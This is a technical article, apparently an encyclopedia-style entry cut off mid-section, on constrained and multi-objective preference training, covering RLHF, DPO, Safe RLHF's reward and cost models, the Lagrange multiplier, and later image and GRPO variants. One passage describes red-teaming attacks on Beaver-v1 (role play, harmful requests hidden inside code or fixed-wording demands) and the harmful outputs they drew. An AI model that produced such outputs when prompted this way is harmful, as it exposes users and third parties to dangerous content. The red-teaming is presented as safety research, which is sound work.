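# Constrained and multi-objective preference training of language models

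## Preference training, constraints and trade-offs

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The best-known form, popularized by ChatGPT, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Each response usually gets a single score.

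Constrained and multi-objective preference training use several scores, most often one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A constrained method maximizes one score while keeping another within a limit. A multi-objective method trades the scores off, for instance by maximizing a weighted sum. Both build on the mathematics of single-score training, which involves two models. The policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen model from which training starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning.

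### From comparisons to a score

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and this is one intuition that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for collecting comparisons. To turn comparisons into numbers, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

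$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a score gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

The reward model supplies these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

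Because only the differences between scores matter, adding the same constant to every response's score for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless for a reward, but a safety limit such as "cost at most zero" is meaningless until the zero point is fixed, and comparisons alone cannot fix it.

### The KL-penalized objective

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to train the policy for the highest average score. In practice developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model:

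$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, the KL penalty remains the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

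This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the task is to maximize the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, or equivalently to minimize the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving $r/\beta$ inside the logarithm puts $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ in the denominator. Those values do not sum to one over all responses, so one divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to get a proper distribution:

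$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of reward over $\beta$ and normalizes the results.

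A small example shows how strongly the exponential favors high-reward responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability one third under the reference model: a refusal with reward 0, a careful answer with reward 1, and a harmful answer with reward 3. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplying factors are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the optimal policy refuses about 4% of the time, answers carefully 11%, and gives the harmful answer 84%. Raising $\beta$ to 3 lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 53%, and reducing $\beta$ to 0.5 raises it to 98%.

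A real language model has too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the usual workaround, in which an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples responses, scores each one with the reward model and the KL penalty, and adjusts the policy slightly. Training therefore approximates the closed-form solution, and how closely it does so is an empirical question.

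### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to do without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Let $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ stand for the logarithm of the ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. It is positive where the policy has made the response likelier and negative where it has made it rarer. Taking logarithms of the closed form and solving for the reward gives

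$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting by maximum likelihood yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

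$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\pi(x,y_w) - \rho_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is an ordinary supervised loss over a fixed set of preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and has the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. In the three-response case, the reference model gives the harmful and careful answers equal probability, while the optimal policy makes the harmful one 7.4 times as likely. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, which matches the gap between their rewards and is consistent with the algebra.

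In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue. In later comparisons surveyed by Lambert, reinforcement learning performed slightly better, but developers of leading models still use DPO and similar methods because they are simple. One known weakness of DPO is that its loss rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. As a result, training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster, and shifts that probability to responses that aren't in the data.

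The extent to which DPO and RLHF are equivalent is also disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they match only when the reference model is good enough. For example, if a careful answer has a reward 1 higher than a refusal, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model makes the refusal more than 2.7 times as likely as the careful answer, the optimal policy still refuses more often than it answers carefully. The DPO loss can fall while the policy still favors the worse response. The example is sound, but the substitution behind DPO is an algebraic identity whichever response the optimal policy favors. The problem comes at least as much from the KL-penalized objective, because that policy is its optimum.

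### Why one score seemed too few

Everything so far assumes that "better" is one quantity. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with two responses to the question of how to become a serial killer. One gives a full, well-organized answer, while the other refuses and points out the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so an annotator who must pick one has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

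Annotators will not all choose the same response. If half pick the refusal and half the full answer, the Bradley–Terry fit gives both responses the same score. The scores then don't distinguish a deep disagreement about priorities from a pair of responses that nobody can tell apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that a single reward also hides differences in preference between groups of people. Lambert argues more generally that modeling preferences this way at best compresses many dimensions into one number.

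Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which they say avoids "confusion" over the tension between the two. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model on safe/unsafe labels, so that a positive cost means an unsafe response. With separate rankings, annotators don't have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness. Developers decide instead, by setting a limit on the cost or a weight for it.

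### Constraints and multipliers

Reinforcement learning already had a framework for limits, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. A policy is feasible if the expected total of each cost is at or below its threshold, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward.

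Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a language model. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, with a transition that appends the token. But the reward and cost models score only the finished response, so every step before the last has zero reward and zero cost. Implementations also usually apply no discount for delay. The total reward of an episode is then $r(x,y)$, and the product of all the token probabilities is $\pi(y \mid x)$. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a distribution over complete responses for each prompt. Lambert notes that the reinforcement learning literature calls this one-step structure a bandit problem, and that multi-turn conversations can bring back the longer horizon.

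The constrained problem keeps the KL-penalized objective and adds one line. In the form that appears in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), with $b$ for the limit, it is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le b$$

The number $b$ is the cost budget. The condition is an expected-cost constraint because it limits the average cost over all prompts and responses. A per-response constraint would be stricter, requiring every sampled response to stay within the limit. Dai and colleagues started with the per-response constraint and relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

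The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - b\big)$$

The policy maximizes this expression, $L$, while the multiplier $\lambda$ minimizes it. If the policy exceeds its budget, increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$, so the penalty grows until exceeding the budget no longer raises $L$. If the policy stays under budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ and the constraint has no effect. At the solution, either $\lambda$ is zero or the policy uses its budget exactly.

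For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is a constant, and the rest is the familiar KL-penalized problem with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. The closed form carries over, with $Z_\lambda$ as the new normalizing sum for each prompt:

$$\pi_\lambda = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\;e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

So constraining average cost amounts to using a new reward with the right weight on cost. Huang and colleagues, who write the constraint with safety scores instead of costs, show that the right weight minimizes the dual function, which is the best achievable value of $L$ for each $\lambda$, provided that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) stress in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem has this structure over the space of all distributions, but loses it when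 expressed in terms of the parameters of a neural network policy.

### The three responses under a budget

The three responses also have costs of $-2$ for the refusal, $-1$ for the careful answer and $+2$ for the harmful one. The reference model picks each a third of the time, so its average cost is $-0.33$, which is within a budget of zero. Maximizing reward without a constraint raises the average to 1.49, which is over the budget.

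To restore the limit, one looks for the multiplier at which the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ is zero:

$$-2e^{2\lambda} - e^{1+\lambda} + 2e^{3-2\lambda} = 0$$

The solution is $\lambda \approx 0.61$.

| | Reward | Cost | Reference model | No constraint | Average cost at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 33% | 4% | 24% |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 | 33% | 11% | 35% |
| Harmful answer | 3 | +2 | 33% | 84% | 41% |
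| Average reward | | | 1.33 | 2.65 | 1.59 |
| Average cost | | | −0.33 | 1.49 | 0 |

The constraint holds exactly, but the harmful answer is still the most likely of the three, and is more likely than it was under the reference model. This can happen because the constraint applies to the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. The refusals and careful answers together contribute about $-0.82$ to the average, which the harmful answers cancel entirely. It takes one refusal or two careful answers to offset one harmful answer.

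Tightening the budget to about $-0.96$ raises the multiplier to 1 and reduces the harmful answer's share to 16%. Refusals and careful answers then make up 42% each, but the average reward drops to 0.89, below that of the untrained reference model.

The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best achievable KL-penalized reward rises as the limit is loosened. At a budget of zero, loosening the limit by a small amount raises this reward by about 0.61 times that amount.

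### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Maximizing $r - 0.61c$ from the start would have produced the same policy. Combining several objectives into one, by a weighted sum or another formula, is called scalarization. Li and colleagues state a general problem that includes both approaches, in which some objectives are combined in a weighted sum and others are constraints, each with its own multiplier.

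A fixed weight on cost does not hold the average cost steady when the rewards change. Suppose a retrained reward model gives scores twice as large, so the three rewards become 0, 2 and 6. With the weight still at 0.61, the average cost rises from zero to about 1.6. A constrained method would raise the multiplier until the average was back at zero. However, a fixed weight is easier to train with, because the objective does not change during training.

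Different weights and budgets pick out different points on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Without a KL penalty, the front for the three responses, plotted by average reward and average cost, consists of two line segments, one from "always refuse" to "always answer carefully" and the other from there to "always give the harmful answer". Maximizing a weighted sum usually selects one of these three policies. The harmful answer is best when the weight on cost is below two thirds, the careful answer when it is between two thirds and 1, and refusal when it is above 1. The best policy for a budget of zero is on the second segment, with two careful answers for every harmful one and no refusals. At a weight of exactly two thirds, this policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture of those two answers.

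With the KL penalty, the trade-off is between cost and KL-penalized reward. Each weight then has a single best distribution, and a small change in the weight shifts the probabilities slightly instead of switching the policy from one response to another. The penalty also explains the 24% refusal rate in the constrained solution. The reference model often refuses, so eliminating refusals would increase the KL penalty.

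## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models with a learned multiplier

In the example with three responses, a table gave the rewards and costs, and one could solve an equation for the multiplier. Developers of a real language model have to learn rewards and costs from people's judgments and find the multiplier while the policy is changing. Dai and colleagues at Peking University developed a full procedure for this in 2023, called Safe RLHF. To their knowledge, it was the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF.

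### Two rankings and a safety label

In the first of two annotation stages, crowdworkers check a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The label covers the prompt and response together, so a dangerous question with an answer that defuses it counts as safe.

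Annotators then rank several responses to one prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a large dataset collected this way and gives the example of a request for a way to synthesize methamphetamine. Detailed instructions would rank high for helpfulness but count as extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one, so the ranking cannot contradict the safety labels.

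After crowdworkers struggled with this separation in early discussions, Dai and colleagues wrote two guides with examples. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. The data therefore reflect the research team's idea of harm as well as the annotators'.

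### A cost model with a fixed zero

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also needs a fixed zero point, and gets it from the safety labels. Its loss for one pair of responses is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, which "wins" the comparison by having the higher cost. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a response that annotators labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one they labeled safe. The comparison term pushes the cost of $y_w$ above that of the other response, and the two classification terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

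Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of $-1$. The loss is 0.49, the sum of 0.05 for the comparison, 0.13 for the unsafe response and 0.31 for the safe one. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, so a loss with only that term would not penalize the shift. With all three terms, the loss rises to 2.18 because the safe response now has a cost of 2.

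Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms still fit the Bradley–Terry model. They imagine a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The model gives an unsafe response $y$ probability $\sigma(c(x,y)-0)$ of being more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe response probability $\sigma(0-c(x,y))$ of being less harmful. Each safety label thus acts as one more comparison, against $y_0$. This also lets us convert costs to probabilities. If the model fits well, annotators would label a response with a cost of 2 unsafe about 88% of the time.

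Both models started from Meta's LLaMA-7B, with a new output layer that produces a single number. In the first round, the reward model's rankings matched the annotators' on 78% of held-out pairs, and the cost model's matched on 74%. The cost model also gave 96% of responses a cost with the correct sign. That figure fell to 85% in the second round and 86% in the third, perhaps because the later data contained fewer blatant cases.

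### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote a per-response constraint, requiring $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response the policy might produce, and then relaxed it. Practically no language model can satisfy the original constraint, because training scores only a sample of responses and a language model assigns some probability to almost any string of tokens.

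The replacement is an expected-cost constraint, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$, so the cost budget is $-d$. A positive $d$ requires the average cost to be below zero, which leaves a margin. Dai and colleagues used a budget of 0 in the first round and $-3$ afterwards. They describe $d$ as a control on the probability of harmful responses, but it affects that probability only indirectly, because it limits only the average cost.

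### The policy update

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. For the policy, Dai and colleagues use PPO. The reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ are zero for every token except the last, but the KL penalty applies at every token. If $k_t$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for token $t$, the two training signals are

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \frac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

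Moving away from the reference model therefore lowers the reward and raises the cost, with half of the penalty going to each.

PPO converts each signal into advantages, which estimate how much better or worse things turned out after a token than expected. With $\hat A^r_t$ for the reward advantage and $q_t$ for the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, the reward loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(q_t\hat A^r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^r_t\big)\Big]$$

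The clipping, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than 10% in the favored direction in one update. The cost loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ has the same form with cost advantages, and the policy minimizes

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big[\mathcal{L}_R-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big]$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the objective into a weighted average. Reward and cost have equal weight when $\lambda=1$, and cost gets 90% of the weight when $\lambda=9$. A large multiplier therefore shifts weight toward cost without making the updates larger.

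The division also explains the split penalty. Clipping aside, the policy is maximizing the average of

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL coefficient stays at $\beta/2$ for any value of the multiplier $\lambda$. If the whole penalty were in the reward, dividing by $1+\lambda$ would weaken it most when $\lambda$ was largest.

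This problem differs slightly from the constrained problem in the previous section because the KL coefficient, relative to $r-\lambda c$, grows with $\lambda$ instead of staying fixed. The difference is small in the three-response example. With $\beta/2=1$ and a budget of zero, the multiplier is 0.55 instead of 0.61, and no response's probability changes by more than two percentage points.

Dai and colleagues also add a supervised loss on example answers so that the policy keeps its general abilities. RLHF developers often use pretraining text for this, but the group had no access to LLaMA's pretraining text, so they used the instruction data from supervised fine-tuning.

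### The multiplier update

After each policy update, training adjusts the multiplier using $J_C$, the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds the budget:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

The moving average smooths out noise from individual batches. The update rule is gradient ascent on $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$, which keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ positive.

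It also makes the size of each step depend heavily on the multiplier's current value. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 and an average cost 5 above budget, a multiplier of 1 rises to about 1.05, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1005. After a long stretch under budget, the multiplier can therefore be slow to rise when costs climb again.

Li and colleagues class Safe RLHF among the methods without last-iterate convergence guarantees, meaning that these alternating updates have not been proven to make the final policy, as opposed to an average over the run, converge to the constrained optimum. The guarantee is missing even in the idealized setting where the policy can be any distribution.

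### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiments began with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. They ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected new responses from the latest model, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. The reference model for each round was the previous round's policy, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved within a round, but not over all three.

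Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. In some attacks, they asked for role play or for the advantages of something harmful. In others, they embedded the harmful request in a demand for fixed wording or program code. Beaver-v1 responded to one of these by writing a Python function that rated government officials by race. It also gave partial refusals, such as when it declined to answer a question about murder weapons but suggested a few.

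The published version of Dai and colleagues' paper gives the make-up of the data:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs with both responses safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
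| Pairs with one safe response | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Pairs with two unsafe responses fell from 44% of the data to 6%, even though the researchers were adding harder prompts.

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores. Beaver-v3 beat Alpaca-7B in helpfulness by 364 points according to the human judges and 245 according to GPT-4. In harmlessness, it led by 238 points according to the human judges and 268 according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 240 points means winning about four comparisons in five, and a lead of 364 means winning nearly nine in ten.

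The second round mostly reduced harmful responses, while the third mostly raised the helpfulness reward and kept responses largely harmless. A constraint should produce this pattern, because once the policy meets the cost limit, lowering the cost further does not improve the objective.

### Separate rankings against a single preference

To test the value of separate rankings, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the first round's responses with one overall preference. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. In the quality checks, the researchers' agreement with the crowdworkers fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Ordinary PPO on the single preference made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

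The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the larger version of BeaverTails, which also ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the level Dai and colleagues found for a single preference. Agreement was much higher only on the safe/unsafe label, at 81.68%. The two projects used different data, but asking separate questions evidently does not always make annotators more consistent.

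The training results are stronger. The BeaverTails experiments include win rates against Alpaca-7B for several methods, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Cost from 14 classifiers, highest output | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Cost from 14 classifiers, mean output | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on one combined preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
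| PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Safe RLHF beats training on a combined preference by 20 points in helpfulness and 14 in harmlessness. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later found a smaller gap on better data. They trained three Alpaca models, based on successive generations of Meta's Llama, with each kind of label. Separate preferences raised the helpfulness win rate by 3 to 6 points. For harmlessness, the gain was between 5 and 6 points on two models and only 0.4 on the oldest. Both comparisons change the algorithm as well as the labels, so they do not isolate the effect of annotation.

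### Fixed weights and plain classifiers

Dai and colleagues also compared the learned multiplier with a fixed weight, training on $r-\nu c$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights up to 0.5 and weights of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

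In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier has the same optimum as the constrained problem, so this result needs an explanation. The best weight may have fallen between the values tested. A moving multiplier may also help during a short training run by weighting safety heavily early and less later. And the fixed-weight formula, as Dai and colleagues write it, doesn't divide by $1+\nu$. At a weight of 100, the combined score is far larger than the KL penalty, so the high-weight runs differ from Safe RLHF in the relative strength of that penalty as well as in the balance between reward and cost. The experiment supports the claim that Safe RLHF found a good balance without a search over weights, although someone still had to choose the budget.

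Dai and colleagues tested the other half of the cost model's design by replacing the cost with the raw output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. This is likely because a classifier is trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, not to score a detailed set of dangerous instructions above a vague one. Rankings supply that information, so the cost falls as the policy's responses become less harmful, even before they are safe.

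Ji and colleagues add an explanation for the weak results with 14 classifiers in BeaverTails. A response that falls into several harm categories is not necessarily worse than a response in just one, yet averaging the classifiers penalizes it more. Using the highest classifier output instead avoids this problem and did somewhat better. A cost model trained on rankings without safety labels can order responses by harm, but it has no meaningful zero. The multiplier therefore has no threshold for adjustment, and the method reduces to a fixed weight.

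### Limits of the experiments

All of Dai and colleagues' results come from one 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023 that had little safety training. Reducing harmful responses from a starting rate of 53% is much easier than improving a model that already refuses most dangerous requests. The dialogues were single-turn, so the experiments do not cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

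The researchers assembled their own evaluation prompts because they found no existing set that tested both helpfulness and harmlessness. They wrote some for the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets, and held back a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The test prompts therefore closely resembled the training data, which favors the Beaver models. GPT-4's harmlessness judgments also partly reflected how well responses followed the user's instructions, because it was told to favor responses that did so. The human labels avoid that problem, but the annotators applied the same definition of harm that had shaped the cost model.

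### The datasets and their later use

The Peking University group released its datasets, including BeaverTails, which contains 333,963 safety annotations. Ji and colleagues describe these as question-answer pairs, but there are only 99,734 distinct pairs, drawn from 16,851 prompts, with an average of 3.3 annotations each. The dataset also has 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 55% of the annotations are "unsafe" labels, because the prompts came mostly from red-teaming and the answers from Alpaca-7B. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that some categories, such as child abuse, have few examples.

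PKU-SafeRLHF, released in 2024, has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference annotations. It expands the 14 harm categories to 19 and grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, while severe harm affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and people and AI annotated the answers jointly.

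Ji and colleagues used this data to check whether a cost of zero matched the line people draw between safe and unsafe answers. Annotators graded the safety of answers on a scale where 3 or below meant unsafe, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. The classification terms had therefore put the boundary in the right place, at least on average.

Researchers still train with the Beaver models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its reward and cost from the project's "unified" models, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds and used only for evaluation. Other researchers have changed the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF requires safety with high statistical confidence instead of on average, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

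### Safe RLHF with images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. An image can make a harmless-looking question dangerous, and fine-tuning a language model on images can erase some of its earlier safety training. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has images from web searches in 20 harm categories, about 32,000 prompts, and separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. Annotators applied safe/unsafe labels inconsistently because they focused on different parts of an image, so the dataset uses graded labels instead.

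The algorithm differs from the original in two places. In the cost loss, a coefficient sets how much the classification terms count relative to the comparison term. The other change puts a ceiling on the multiplier, which the paper calls a budget bound:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big(\lambda+\alpha(J_C-b)\big)$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost itself, $b$ is the budget, and the projection moves any value outside the range to the nearest endpoint. Without the ceiling, the multiplier could grow until the model collapsed. In the training run that Ji and colleagues plot, the multiplier rose quickly to the ceiling while the model was over budget and stayed there as unsafe responses became rarer. It then oscillated with the cost before declining to zero.

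Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model reached 82% accuracy, but the cost model reached 55%, barely better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79%.

Ji and colleagues tested Safe RLHF-V on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using five benchmarks. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Safe RLHF-V won more than half of the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness in every case, although the lowest win rate was 53%. Training for one quality alone could improve that quality much more. On BeaverTails-V, PPO for safety alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a safety win rate of 96%, compared with 58% for Safe RLHF-V. DPO for helpfulness alone gave the same model a safety win rate of 24%. The paper's headline gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to a 50% win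 rate, which would make them win rates of about 67%.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the fixed-weight comparison with Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed weight, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the multiplier could adapt, the win rates for both qualities ended near 70% regardless of its starting value. This is better evidence for a learned multiplier than the original comparison of seven weights, because it shows directly that a poor starting value does little damage.

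### From PPO to group comparisons

Newer versions often replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which can cancel the multiplier's effect. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) gives an example where the base reward for a harmful prompt is 1 minus the probability $p$ that the response gives harmful help, and the constraint penalizes the same $p$. The combined score is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Raising $\lambda$ widens the gaps between scores by the same factor, and dividing by their spread cancels the change. Safe RLHF's own division by $1+\lambda$ doesn't cancel the multiplier's effect, because the reward and cost come from different models and changing $\lambda$ still shifts the balance between them.

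*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by standardizing the reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same method to models that control robots.

Han's experiments, on an image-and-text model with 2 billion parameters, also show how much the results depend on an accurate zero in the cost scores. Han set one budget for harmful help and another for refusing harmless requests, and took both costs from a general-purpose model not trained for the task. That model overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the multiplier on refusals kept climbing even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The climbing multiplier worked against the harm constraint. On held-out adversarial prompts, 7.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO without budgets. After Han corrected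 the scores with a few hundred labeled responses, the figure fell to 4.8%.

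## Setting the cost budget and keeping the multiplier stable

Developers who use a learned multiplier have to choose a cost budget, the multiplier's starting value, and its step size. All three depend on the scale of the learned cost model's scores, which have no natural unit.

### What a budget of −3 means

Zero is the only point on the cost scale with a clear meaning, because it marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. But that boundary is learned from annotators' labels, and Dai and colleagues' cost models misclassify some responses.

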